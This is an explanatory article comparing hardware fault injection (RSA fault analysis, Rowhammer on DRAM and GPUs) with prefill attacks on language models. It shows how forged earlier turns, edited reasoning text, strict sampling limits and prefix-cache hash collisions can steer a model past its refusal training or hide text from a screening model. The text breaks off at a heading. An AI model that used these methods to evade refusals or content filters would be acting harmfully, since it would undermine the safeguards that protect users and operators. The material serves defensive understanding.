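# Fault injection, prefill attacks and the decoder state of language models as an attack surface

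## What is a fault injection attack, and what is a prefill attack?

In a fault injection attack, the attacker deliberately causes errors in a computing device's hardware while it runs, for instance by briefly disturbing the power supply or aiming a laser pulse at the chip, so that a stored value or a step of the program changes in a way that helps the attacker. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first words of a reply by a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and the model continues from there. A model that would have declined a harmful request may then answer it.

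Research on faults is decades older than research on prefill attacks. In *SoK* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues begin their history of faults in 1975, with a report of cosmic rays upsetting circuits in satellites. They date the security research to 1997, when a theoretical result showed that hardware faults could compromise encryption. According to Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine's *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026), prefill attacks date to 2023, when researchers first showed that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

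The two attacks are similar in that neither requires tampering with the input. An attacker who injects a fault into a payment terminal can enter any PIN, and one who prefills a model's reply can leave the user's question unchanged.

### State, input and rule

One description fits both a chip and a language model: the state machine. At every moment the machine is in some state, which is whatever it carries from one step to the next. An input arrives, and a fixed rule takes the present state and the input to a new state and an output. With $q$ for the state and $a$ for the input, the rule has two parts:

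$$q_{\text{next}} = \delta(q, a), \qquad \text{output} = \sigma(q, a).$$

A door that can be open or closed is a finite-state machine with two states. A laptop is also one because its memory is finite, though it has astronomically many states. Dullien's 2017 paper, *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, builds a general theory of software exploitation on this model.

Security claims usually concern a system's inputs and outputs. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2022) give the example of a small password manager that asks for a PIN. An attacker who does not know the PIN (the input) should have no practical way of getting the password list (the output). Such a claim assumes that the program's rule for updating its state works and that nothing else changes that state.

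*Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (Yuce, Schaumont and Witteman, 2020) classifies attackers by the assumption each one exploits. An input-output attacker exploits the assumption that no input is malformed. A memory attacker, such as a malicious program on the same device, exploits the assumption that a program's memory is private. A hardware fault attacker exploits the assumption that the hardware executes the software correctly. So the input-output attacker chooses $a$, while the other two target the memory or hardware directly. Under the definition in *InjectV* (Lentini, Fardo and colleagues, 2026), a fault can strike registers, memory or control logic. Registers and memory hold the state, and control logic carries out the rule.

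A PIN check illustrates the difference. *Detecting Fault Injection Attacks with Runtime Verification* (Kassem and Falcone, 2019) works through a short program that keeps a counter of remaining tries, starting at three. When a user enters a PIN, the program tests whether the counter is above zero, compares the entered PIN with the correct one, and briefly stores the result as true or false. It then tests the stored result, and either marks the user as authenticated and resets the counter if the result is true, or lowers the counter by one if it is false.

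An attacker who can only supply inputs has to guess a four-digit PIN. With three tries, the chance of success is 3 in 10,000, and the designer can reduce it by requiring a longer PIN. A longer PIN doesn't help against an attacker who can inject a fault. That attacker can enter a wrong PIN, let the comparison return false, and corrupt the stored result before the program reads it. The program then proceeds as if the PIN were correct. Kassem and Falcone call this a test inversion. The attacker can also cause one by making the processor skip the instruction that acts on the result, which disrupts the program's execution but leaves the stored value unchanged.

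A proof that covers every input does not rule out fault attacks. The threat model in *Efficient Symbolic Execution of Software under Fault Attacks* (2025) assumes that a property holds on every path through a program and for every input, as long as no fault occurs. The attacker tries to break that property with a limited number of faults.

Most faults don't help an attacker. Lentini and colleagues simulated about 46,000 targeted faults across several versions of a PIN check, and 48 of them broke its security, for example by letting the attacker in or by restoring used PIN attempts. The same number of random faults produced two successful attacks. Surprisingly, the versions with extra software protections allowed about as many successful attacks as the plain one. The simulation places every fault exactly where the experimenter wants it, so these figures don't account for the difficulty of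 placing a fault precisely on a real chip.

How much an attacker gains from reaching the state also depends on how the program arranges it. Dullien compares two programs that each store secrets and return one to anyone who submits its 32-bit password. An attacker limited to inputs can do no better than guess among about four billion passwords. Dullien then lets the attacker flip a single bit of memory outside the registers. One program keeps its data in linked lists, where each entry holds the address of another, and a single flip is enough to extract the secret. The other uses a plain array, and Dullien proved that the flip gives no significant advantage, because an attacker without it could do as well with at most 10,000 extra inputs.

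Dullien's analysis also distinguishes two ways a state can be wrong. The machine may enter what Dullien calls a "weird state", one that corresponds to nothing in the intended design. It then keeps applying its ordinary rule to that state, and the attacker's later inputs can steer the result. Or the machine may reach a normal state by a path that the design does not contain. This happens with the inverted PIN check, where the program enters its usual "comparison true" state after a wrong PIN.

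### How a chat model writes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The serving system, the software between the user and the model, draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It then appends that token to the sequence and runs the model again. A model that generates text this way, with each token depending on all the tokens before it, is called autoregressive.

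*Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and the software to run them, explains that chat-trained models continue a sequence of tokens, just as models without chat training do. A chat template turns a dialogue into one long sequence, with marker tokens that separate the system text (the operator's standing instructions), the user's messages and the assistant's replies. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that what comes next should be a reply, though Hugging Face notes that some models don't need one. Normally nothing follows this marker, and the model writes the first word of the reply.

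Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, put this process into the form of a state machine. The state $x(t)$ is the entire token sequence so far. The input $u(t)$ is either one token from outside or nothing. If someone supplies a token, the rule appends it:

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t).$$

If no one does, the model samples a token $x'$ from its own probabilities and the rule appends that:

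$$x(t+1) = x(t) + x', \qquad x' \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x(t)).$$

Every token therefore comes either from outside or from the model, and either way it becomes part of the state once it is in the sequence. Under the definition, the outside party decides at each step whether to supply a token or let the model write. Bhargava and colleagues point out that people who build their own systems generally have this choice, while users of an existing service may not. Later work has extended this idea, and *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that treat language models as dynamical systems.

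In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) reach the same view of the token sequence while studying a different problem, the role of the intermediate text that reasoning models write before they answer. They compare the model to a person who sits in a room with a problem on a whiteboard and loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word, so anything worth keeping has to go on the board. The board stands for the token sequence, and Levy and colleagues conclude that altering the sequence changes the course of all later computation.

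In practice, the model reuses earlier computation at each step. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, computes a key and a value for each token in each attention layer. The model uses these lists of numbers to find and retrieve information from earlier tokens when it processes later ones. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new tokens arrive, so the serving system stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Levy and colleagues regard the cache as a way to save work, since the model could rebuild everything in it from the tokens. That is correct as long as the cache matches the tokens. A change to the cache alone could alter the next token without changing the visible text so far.

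Developers use refusal training to teach a model to decline harmful requests. According to Struppek and colleagues, this training often makes refusal tokens very likely immediately after a harmful prompt. It does not add a check, like the one in the PIN program, that must pass before an answer can begin. Companies that run their own models can add separate input and output filters. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can turn such filters off, which leaves refusal training as the main safeguard.

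### What a prefill changes

A prefill is text placed at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Struppek and colleagues define it formally. Let $x$ be the request and $y_1, y_2, \ldots$ the tokens of the reply. Ordinarily the model $M$ samples every token of the reply, including the first, from

$$P_M(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}).$$

In a prefill attack, the attacker fixes the first $k$ tokens as $\hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_k$, and sampling starts at the token after them:

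$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_k).$$

The request $x$ is the same in both expressions, and so is the function $P_M$, because the attacker has not retrained the model or edited its parameters. The only difference is that the attacker, rather than the model, chose $k$ of the tokens that the next token depends on. If those tokens read like the start of a helpful answer, the model is less likely to continue with a refusal.

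Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, define the attack in the same way but count positions from the start of the whole chat sequence, so the count includes the template's markers. The fixed tokens sit at the beginning of the assistant's turn, where the model's own words would otherwise start. Yang and colleagues distinguish a short fixed opening from a "deep" prefill, which runs to several sentences or a good part of an answer.

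Prefilling also has ordinary uses, which AI companies have taught their customers. An older Anthropic guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it for skipping introductory remarks, keeping a character in role-play and enforcing an output format. For example, a reply that starts with an opening brace goes straight into JSON, a data format that other programs can read. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, models from Claude 4.6 onward no longer accept a request that ends in a partly written reply, and better instruction-following has made most uses of prefilling unnecessary. The page lists getting around unnecessary refusals among the former uses, so legitimate developers were also using prefills to keep a model from refusing.

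People who run language models also use "prefill" for the stage in which the model reads the whole prompt and fills the KV cache, before it produces its first output token. "Prompt processing" is a clearer name for that stage, and it leaves "prefill" free to mean the opening of a reply. The two meanings are easy to confuse because a prefilled opening is already in the sequence when generation starts, so the model usually reads it during prompt processing, together with the request.

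A prefill is harder to classify as an attack on state, input or rule. Bhargava and colleagues define any token from outside as an input, whether it appears in the user's question or in the reply. The hardware is also sound, and the model computes its probabilities as designed. But the fixed tokens stand where the model's own earlier output should be, and in the PIN check the attacker overwrote the stored output of an earlier step. The classification matters for defence, because designers handle hostile inputs by filtering them and training the model against them, and corrupted state by checking that stored data has not changed.

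## How does a fault corrupt a device, and what does the attacker gain?

A clock signal marks the start of each step a processor takes. At every tick, the processor's registers store whatever values have arrived from the circuits that feed them. Designers leave enough time between ticks for those values to settle. If a value hasn't settled by the next tick, the register stores the wrong bits, and the next step computes with them.

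Two standard physical methods disrupt this timing. In a clock glitch, the attacker makes a clock tick come too early. In a voltage glitch, the attacker briefly disturbs the power supply, which typically makes the transistors switch more slowly, so values arrive late. Both methods tend to disturb large parts of the chip at once, so the attacker controls the effect mostly by choosing when to glitch the chip.

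The other two methods affect smaller parts of the chip. *BlockJack* (Wang, Boy and colleagues, 2026), a study of fault attacks on language-model servers, explains that an electromagnetic pulse induces brief currents in one area of a chip, while a focused laser disturbs selected circuit elements. The laser's light frees electric charge in the silicon, which can switch a transistor. The laser is the most precise of the four methods, but the attacker usually has to open the chip's package first.

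### Faults from software

These four methods require equipment on or next to the device. An attacker can also cause hardware faults by running software on the device.

An attacker can cause faults by abusing a processor's power-saving controls. Processors lower their clock frequency and supply voltage when the workload is light, and system software controls both settings. If the voltage is too low for the frequency, values arrive late, as in a voltage glitch. In *CLKSCREW* (2017), Tang, Sethumadhavan and Stolfo used these controls on an Android phone to cause faults inside TrustZone, a protected area of Arm processors that the phone's main operating system can't read. They extracted an encryption key from TrustZone and got it to accept code they had signed themselves. In *Plundervolt* (2020), Murdock, Oswald and colleagues lowered the voltage of Intel processors to corrupt computations inside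 SGX, Intel's protected area, and recovered secret keys.

Both attacks assume that the attacker already controls the operating system. The faults gave the attacker further access by breaking the protection of TrustZone and SGX, which exist to keep secrets even from the operating system.

Rowhammer, the other software route, requires much less privilege. An ordinary program repeatedly accesses memory it is allowed to use, and this flips bits in neighbouring memory that may belong to someone else.

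### The fault model

A fault model specifies the location, timing, number of affected bits, effect and duration of the faults an attacker can cause.

A fault's location can be specified as precisely as one bit of one register or as loosely as one half of the computation. The required timing also varies. A fault that inverts a PIN check must strike in the short interval between the comparison and the test of its result, while a bit in a stored password can be flipped at any time before the program next reads it. The number of flipped bits matters most for memory with error correction, which can repair one wrong bit but not several.

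A fault may flip a bit, hold it at 0 or 1 whatever the program writes there, replace a whole value with a random one, or make the processor skip an instruction. Security researcher Eloi Sanfèlix compares fault injection to "nopping", in which a programmer replaces an instruction with one that does nothing.

A fault can last anywhere from a single computation to the life of the chip. A glitch may corrupt one value that the program soon overwrites, while a flipped memory bit stays wrong until something rewrites it. *Bug Attacks* (2008) covers permanent flaws in the chip's design, such as a multiplier that gives a wrong answer for one particular pair of numbers. An attacker who knows about such a flaw can exploit it without touching the device, by supplying an input that triggers it.

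Designers need a fault model because a proof that a device resists faults covers only the faults in the model. Sanfèlix notes that attackers often succeed without knowing exactly what kind of fault they are injecting, so they can do without a model.

### How one wrong signature reveals a key

Security research on faults began with a 1997 result by Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, in *On the importance of checking cryptographic protocols for faults*. The result concerns RSA, a widely used method for signing digital messages, and places almost no requirements on the fault.

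An RSA signer picks two large primes, $p$ and $q$, and publishes their product $N$ together with an exponent $e$. The signer keeps a second exponent, $d$, secret. The signature on a message $x$ is

$$S = x^d \bmod N,$$

where "mod" means the remainder after division. Anyone can check the signature by computing $S^e \bmod N$, which should give back $x$. Anyone who can split $N$ into its two primes can also compute $d$ and forge signatures. For primes hundreds of digits long, nobody has published a practical way to do that on ordinary computers.

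A toy example uses the primes 11 and 13, so $N = 143$. With $e = 7$, the secret exponent is 103. The signature on the message 5 is $5^{103} \bmod 143 = 125$.

Most implementations don't compute this number directly. They compute one half of the signature modulo each prime and then combine the halves, using a rule called the Chinese remainder theorem. The numbers in each half are only half as long, which makes signing about four times faster. Here the halves are

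$$S_1 = 5^{103} \bmod 11 = 4, \qquad S_2 = 5^{103} \bmod 13 = 8.$$

The only number from 0 to 142 that leaves remainder 4 when divided by 11 and remainder 8 when divided by 13 is 125.

Now suppose a fault occurs while the device computes the first half, and $S_1$ comes out as 6. The second half is still 8. The device combines the two as usual and outputs 138, which leaves remainder 6 when divided by 11 and 8 when divided by 13. An attacker who has both the correct and faulty signatures subtracts one from the other and gets 13. The greatest common divisor of 13 and 143 is 13, one of the secret primes.

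This works because one half is wrong and the other is right. Both signatures leave the same remainder when divided by 13, so their difference must be a multiple of 13. They leave different remainders when divided by 11, so the difference can't be a multiple of 11. The only factor it shares with $N$ is therefore 13. In general, if $\hat{S}$ is the faulty signature and the error affects only the half computed modulo $p$,

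$$\gcd(S - \hat{S},\, N) = q.$$

A computer finds greatest common divisors almost instantly, even for numbers far too large to factor. The attacker then divides 143 by 13 to get the other prime, 11, and works out the secret exponent. If both halves had been wrong, the difference would probably have shared no factor with $N$, and the attacker would have learned nothing from it.

The cryptographer Arjen Lenstra noticed that the attacker needs only the message and the faulty signature, not the correct one. Raising the faulty signature to the public exponent gives a number that matches the message modulo only one of the two primes. In the example, $138^7 \bmod 143 = 96$, which differs from the message, 5, by 91. The greatest common divisor of 91 and 143 is again 13.

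In the expanded version of their paper, *On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (2001), Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton stress that the attack works with any kind and any number of errors, at any point in the computation of one half. Their other attacks need a more specific fault, a single flipped bit in a register, and most need many more faults. For a 1024-bit $N$, they estimate that breaking RSA without the shortcut takes about 1,000 faulty signatures. For two protocols that let a device prove its identity, they estimate about 10 faulty runs for Fiat–Shamir and 10,000 for Schnorr. The Fiat–Shamir attack doesn't need precise timing either, because the fault can occur at any moment while a smartcard waits for its next message.

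Boneh and colleagues described all these attacks as theoretical. They knew of no published physical experiment, and they thought the sensors built into most smartcards probably made useful faults not worth inducing. That judgement looks weaker now that Murdock and colleagues have used the same calculation to recover an RSA key with Plundervolt. Accidental faults are dangerous too. If a rare computer error caused a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites, to issue one faulty certificate, anyone who received it could try to compute the authority's key. The simplest remedy is for the device to check each signature before releasing it.

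Attacks that compare correct and faulty outputs are called differential fault analysis. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon extended the idea to DES, then a standard cipher. DES works in rounds, each of which mixes the data with part of the key. If a fault changes a few bits shortly before the last round, only some values of that round's key are consistent with the difference between the two outputs. The attacker discards the rest and repeats the process with new faults until few candidates remain. The attacker needs to know more about the fault than in the RSA attack, because they have to reason about where it struck. Even so, according to Boneh and colleagues, some of Biham and Shamir's techniques can recover the key of a cipher whose design the attacker doesn't know.

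### Rowhammer

In the RSA attack, the attacker learns a secret from a wrong output. Rowhammer attackers more often change data the computer relies on, such as a record of who may access what.

DRAM, the main memory of nearly all computers, stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks, so the memory controller refreshes every row of cells at regular intervals. Repeatedly activating one row makes the cells in nearby rows leak faster, and a cell that loses too much charge before its next refresh changes its value.

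Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that this happens in ordinary commercial memory. They found errors in 110 of 129 modules made between 2008 and 2014. According to a later summary, *RowHammer* (2016), the earliest vulnerable module dated from 2010, and every module from 2012 and 2013 was vulnerable. Newer manufacturing processes pack cells more closely, which makes them harder to isolate from each other.

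According to Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem*, an attacker who wants more than a crash must flip bits reliably and get another program, or the operating system, to place sensitive data in the vulnerable memory cells. Attackers often target page tables, the records that map the memory addresses a program uses to physical locations. A flip that changes one of those locations may give the program access to memory that the operating system meant to keep from it, and the attacker may then be able to take full control of the machine.

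Manufacturers responded with target row refresh, a defence that detects heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and in 2020 the TRRespass attack got around it by hammering many rows at once. DDR5, the newest generation of standard computer memory, resisted attack better at first. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) note in *TFL* that ZenHammer, the first successful attack on DDR5, produced bit flips in only one of ten modules.

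In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 devices they tested. They used the flips to gain full administrator control of a desktop computer with default settings in as little as 109 seconds. According to The Hacker News (2025), possible targets also include the secret RSA keys of another customer's virtual machine on the same server.

All 15 devices came from SK Hynix, so the result isn't a failure rate for DDR5 in general. SecurityWeek reported that the team chose a single manufacturer because reverse-engineering the defences took so much work, and that the team warned against assuming other manufacturers' memory is safe. Refreshing the memory three times as often stopped the attack but slowed the computer by 8.4%.

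Error-correcting memory, common in servers, offers incomplete protection against injected faults. It stores extra check bits alongside the data, which usually let it correct one wrong bit in a block and detect two. If three or more bits are wrong, it may "correct" the block to a wrong value without reporting an error. Engineers designed the scheme for occasional random errors, but an attacker can try to cause several in the same block.

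The research group VUSec at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam announced the first reliable way around this protection in *ECCploit* (2018). *ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later described an attack on Intel servers with DDR4 error-correcting memory. The attack corrupted the public RSA keys that a server used to check signatures, and the server then accepted messages that the owner of the original key had never signed. A corrupted key contains a different $N$, often one that is much easier to factor, so an attacker can work out a matching secret exponent without learning the original secret key.

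Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large AI models, have their own memory. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. The attack produced only eight bit flips across four memory banks, enough to cut the accuracy of some machine-learning models by up to 80%. Three attacks published in 2026, GeForge, GDDRHammer and GPUBreach, corrupted the GPU's page tables and took control of the whole computer.

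All of these attacks required error correction to be off. According to *GPUBreach* (2026), that is a realistic condition. Error correction slows this type of GPU by up to 10% and uses about 6% of its memory, and two cloud providers rented out these cards with it disabled by default. NVIDIA's main advice was to turn it on.

Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found that this advice wasn't sufficient. With error correction off, they produced far more flips than the earlier attacks had reported for the same card:

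| Attack on an NVIDIA A6000 | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---:|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

With so many flips, some fall in the same block. Lin and colleagues still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour with error correction turned on. Each error stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. They estimate that a cloud machine under this attack would be out of service for more than five hours a day.

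They also took full control of the host computer with error correction turned on. One triple flip went undetected, so nothing crashed. Double flips did trigger an alarm, but the GPU took about ten milliseconds to stop the attacker's program, and the program needed less than one. The double-flip version works only if the IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, is off. Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the final stage took under two minutes.

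Lin and colleagues demonstrated this takeover on only one model of card, with no other customers sharing it. They produced no bit flips on the GPUs they tested that use HBM, the stacked memory in most data-centre AI chips, or on newer cards with the same type of memory as the A6000. Those chips may have better defences, or the attack patterns may not suit them. DDR5 also looked much safer before the Phoenix attack.

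### Weird machines

A fault lasts an instant, but the program usually keeps running, and much of the attacker's gain comes from what the program does next. A hardware fault can put the program into one of the weird states that Dullien describes, as can a programming mistake or an error in copying the program.

A program that keeps running from a weird state becomes what Dullien calls a "weird machine". Each input from the attacker acts as an instruction, and an exploit is a sequence of inputs that violates a security property. Nobody designed this machine, so the attacker has to discover what its instructions do, and defenders find it hard to prove that a given error is harmless.

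In Dullien's comparison, for example, a linked-list program stores each entry in three neighbouring memory cells, which hold a password, a secret and the address of the next entry. The attacker stores a few entries, and then the victim stores one. The attacker then flips a single bit, which raises one of the stored addresses by one. When the program follows that address, it starts reading an entry one cell late, so it reads the attacker's secret as a password, the address after it as a secret, and the victim's password as an address.

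The attacker now submits their own secret as if it were a password. The program finds a match, prints the "secret" and marks the three cells as free. To do that, it writes the address of the next free space into the last cell, on top of the victim's password. The attacker can work out that address and submit it as a password, and the program then returns the victim's secret.

In this attack, changing one bit of data makes the program overwrite the password, even though every instruction runs exactly as the programmer wrote it.

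Dullien considers three attackers who can flip one bit. The strongest can pause the program at any moment and flip any bit in memory, including the registers. The second can do the same, but not in the registers. The weakest can cause a flip only at one fixed point in the program, which Dullien regards as closer to real attacks. The analysis uses the second attacker, which is deliberately made unrealistically strong because a program that withstands it will also withstand weaker ones.

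The proof that the plain-array program withstands this attacker starts from the five effects a flip can have on the program. Three change a stored password or secret, or erase an entry, and leave the program in a normal state. An attacker who knew the password could have done the same with ordinary inputs, and one who didn't know it still doesn't know the altered version. The other two effects lead to weird states, in which two entries share a password or an entry holds an empty secret. The program can do very little from those states, and an attacker without the flip could get the same outputs by sending more inputs. The array contains no addresses, so no flip can make the program treat one kind of data as another.

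This proof covers a single bit flip in a toy program and assumes the registers are not corrupted. A Rowhammer attacker has less choice over which cells flip, because that depends on the physical chip, but may be able to flip thousands of them.

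## What sets a language model's state besides the prompt?

Much of a language model's state arrives with each request, and the sender can often write it directly. An attacker who uses Rowhammer, by contrast, has to work hard to change a few bits of a computer's state.

A decoder-state input is anything other than the prompt that someone outside the model can set and on which the model's next token depends. A decoder is a model that writes one token after another, and the prompt is the system and user text. A person typing into a chat app normally controls only the user text, because the app builds the rest of the request. The developer of the app controls more, because the app calls the model through an API, an interface that lets other programs use a service. Whoever runs the machine controls everything. This table lists the inputs roughly in order of the access they need:

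| Input | Who can normally set it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier assistant turns | Developers | The conversation before the current reply |
| Sampling limits | Developers, within the service's rules | Which tokens the server can draw |
| Reply prefill | Developers, on some services | The first tokens of the reply |
| Reasoning text | Developers, on a few services | The text between the request and the answer |
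| Cached state from other requests | The serving system, though other customers may influence it | The stored keys and values for the start of the sequence |
| KV cache, activations and weights | Whoever controls the machine | The model's computation itself |

### Earlier turns

Most chat services keep no memory of a conversation between calls to the model. A chatbot seems to remember because the client, the program that calls the model, sends the whole conversation with each new message. According to *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's API works this way by default, and the earlier assistant messages in a request don't have to come from its model, Claude. Developers can write their own, for instance to show Claude examples of good answers.

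The client often supplies the record of what a language model said earlier, and the system accepts that record without checking it. Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) point out in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* that this lets an attacker pass off text the model never wrote as its previous output.

Some services can now store the conversation themselves. Anthropic is testing threads, which let a client send only the new messages and expire five minutes after the last request. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash* tells developers to keep multi-turn conversations on Google's servers. Clients of both companies can still send the history themselves, and Google's other interface still expects them to.

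### One sequence of tokens

The serving system turns the system text, the earlier turns and any prefill into a single sequence before the model reads them. With $s$ for the system text, $u_1$ and $u_2$ for two user messages, $a_1$ for the reply between them and $\hat{y}$ for a prefill, the sequence is

$$x = (s,\; u_1,\; a_1,\; u_2,\; \hat{y}),$$

plus the chat template's markers. These are tokens too, and the model processes them with the same weights as all the others. Training teaches the model to respond differently to text in different roles, so the markers affect its behaviour. They don't prove who wrote anything. If a developer invents $a_1$, the sequence is identical to one in which the model wrote those words itself.

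An earlier reply also differs from a prefill in that it normally ends with a marker that closes the assistant's turn. In a code comment in *server : Prefilling assistant message in openai compatible API*, matteo and Nguyen explain that llama.cpp, a program for running open-weight models, creates a prefill by leaving that marker off the last assistant message. The turn is still open, so the model continues from the supplied text.

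A service can prevent this by always opening a new assistant turn. A developer on OpenAI's developer forum tried to make the model's answer start with a particular character, but the model began a new answer instead. According to a reply in the thread, *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions*, OpenAI's chat API always opens a new turn by adding its own assistant marker, which developers don't see, so a supplied assistant message can only serve as history.

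### Which services accept a prefill

Policies on prefills changed quickly in 2026. Brůna and colleagues found that OpenAI's two main text interfaces ignored a supplied assistant turn and produced a fresh response. OpenAI doesn't seem to have removed a feature, since, according to the forum reply, the company had never offered a way to continue a partly written answer.

Anthropic removed prefilling on 5 February 2026, when it launched Claude Opus 4.6, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. The company says it did so because newer models follow instructions better. Claude 4.5 and earlier models still accept prefills until they are retired, and the cloud companies that offer Claude set their own retirement dates.

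On those older models, a prefill also turns off extended thinking, the reasoning that Claude can write before its answer. The API returns only the model's continuation, so the developer's program has to join it to the prefill to show the full reply.

Google stopped supporting prefills starting with Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and the change applies to all future Gemini models. Both models were available by 21 July 2026, according to the vendor EvoLink. The change should therefore also cover Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on 13 October. In its migration guide, Google doesn't explain the change but tells developers to replace prefills with system instructions or output schemas when they want to skip introductory remarks or force a format.

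DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, offers prefilling as a beta feature. Its guide *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* gives the example of starting a reply with the opening of a code block, which forces the model to answer in code. Brůna and colleagues confirmed that the feature worked with DeepSeek V4 Flash, released in April 2026. LiteLLM is software that connects programs to many AI services, and its guide *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* also lists the French company Mistral as supporting prefills.

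Brůna and colleagues found one provider whose main interface refused prefills while another interface to the same model accepted them. Each interface has its own code for turning a request into a token sequence, so a provider that wants to block prefills has to do so in every one. The researchers reported their findings to the affected providers in May 2026.

Brůna and colleagues count the removal of prefills among the practical defences against attack. Anthropic's and Google's migration guides treat prefilling as an old technique for controlling output and concentrate on replacements for it, without presenting the removal as a defence. The removal covers only the last turn, and Anthropic notes that developers can still place assistant messages elsewhere in the conversation.

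### Reasoning text

A reasoning model's answer also depends on the intermediate text it writes. The model may pause during a task to use a tool, such as a web search. The client runs the tool and sends back the result, along with the model's earlier reasoning, so the model can continue where it stopped.

If the service accepts that reasoning as ordinary text, the client can rewrite or invent it. Brůna and colleagues compared six interfaces from four companies, and only DeepSeek's had a reasoning field that developers could edit. They stress that whether such a field is offered depends on the serving system, so the same model could be open to this editing on one service but not on another.

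Anthropic and Google also let clients send reasoning back, but in a protected form. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes signatures that accompany the reasoning in the conversation history, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* describes reasoning blocks tied to a particular model and conversation.

### Limits on sampling

A developer can also influence a reply without writing any of it, by restricting which tokens the server may draw. The usual purpose is to produce output that another program can read. The developer supplies a schema, a description of the required format, and at each step the server works out which tokens the format allows next. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $P(v)$ is the probability the model gives to token $v$, the server draws from

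$$P'(v) = \frac{P(v)}{\sum_{w \in A} P(w)} \quad \text{for } v \in A,$$

and every other token gets probability zero.

Suppose a model has to sort a customer's message and gives "perhaps" a probability of 60%, "yes" 30% and "no" 10%. If the schema allows only "yes" and "no", their probabilities become 75% and 25%. The model's calculation hasn't changed, but its most likely answer is no longer possible. The server then draws a token and adds it to the sequence, and the model conditions on it like any other.

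A token bias is a softer limit, a number $b_v$ that the developer adds to the model's score for a token. Adding it multiplies the token's probability by $e^{b_v}$ before the server rescales the probabilities to add up to one. In the same example without the schema, a bias of 2 on "no" would raise its probability from 10% to about 45%.

A strict enough limit on which tokens are allowed has the same effect as a prefill. If only one token is allowed, the server writes it, however low the probability the model assigned to it. Brůna and colleagues list token biases and system prompts that dictate the form of the answer among the other ways to deliver a fixed opening.

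Anthropic and Google both recommend schemas as a replacement for prefills, so they have partly replaced one decoder-state input with another. A prefill can contain any text and looks like the start of the model's own answer, while developers mostly use schemas to fix the answer's structure and leave the wording to the model. Anthropic introduced schemas as a test feature in November 2025 and made them generally available for several Claude 4.5 models on 29 January 2026, a week before it launched its first model without prefills.

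Anthropic and Google have also reduced other controls over sampling. Temperature, a common setting, adjusts how often the model draws unlikely tokens, and other settings restrict the draw to the most likely ones. Anthropic has rejected changes to these settings since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026. The latest Gemini models ignore such changes, and Google plans to return an error in future. Starting with Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, Anthropic also stopped letting developers force some of its models to begin by using a tool.

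### Cached state from other requests

Processing a prompt takes time, and many requests begin with the same text, such as the long system text that a company's chatbot may put before every customer's question. Later tokens don't change the keys and values of earlier ones, so if two requests start with the same tokens, the server can compute the keys and values for that part once, store them in a prefix cache, and reuse them.

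*Cache Me, Catch You* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used serving systems, enable prefix caching by default, as do the OpenAI and Google Gemini APIs. When the cache works correctly, it saves time and gives no one new influence over the reply, because the model would have computed the same keys and values anyway.

The risk comes from how the server matches new text to stored text. Many systems divide the token sequence into blocks and label each block using a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short number. If a new block's label matches a stored one, the server treats the text as the same and loads the stored keys and values. But two different texts can have the same label, and the fast hash functions in some serving systems made such collisions easy to find deliberately.

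After a false match, the model continues from text that isn't in the request. The user's message and the company's system prompt are intact, so a filter that reads them would find nothing wrong. Wu and colleagues tested this on vLLM and got the server to load the wrong state every time, replacing the real system prompt with a malicious one. Finding a collision took about half an hour on two processor cores. If many customers share the cache, one attacker could affect all of their replies.

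A false match can also hide text from a model. If a company uses a language model to screen messages for harmful content, an attacker could make the server load cached state from harmless text in place of the harmful part, so the model would never process it.

Wu and colleagues found that five of the seven serving systems with prefix caches were open to such collisions. SGLang, one of the exceptions, finds matches by searching a tree of stored token sequences, so it doesn't depend on short labels. Remedies for the others include adding randomness to the labels and using cryptographic hash functions, which are designed to make collisions impractical to find. Keeping each customer's cache separate also helps, but it loses some of the time saved by sharing. vLLM has since adopted fixes that Wu and colleagues proposed.

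Another type of cache stores complete answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. Wu and colleagues planted misleading answers in such a cache and got it to return them in 75% of their tests. This can be just as harmful to the user, but it changes the output without involving the model's state, because the model doesn't run when the cache supplies an answer.

### What the machine's owner can change

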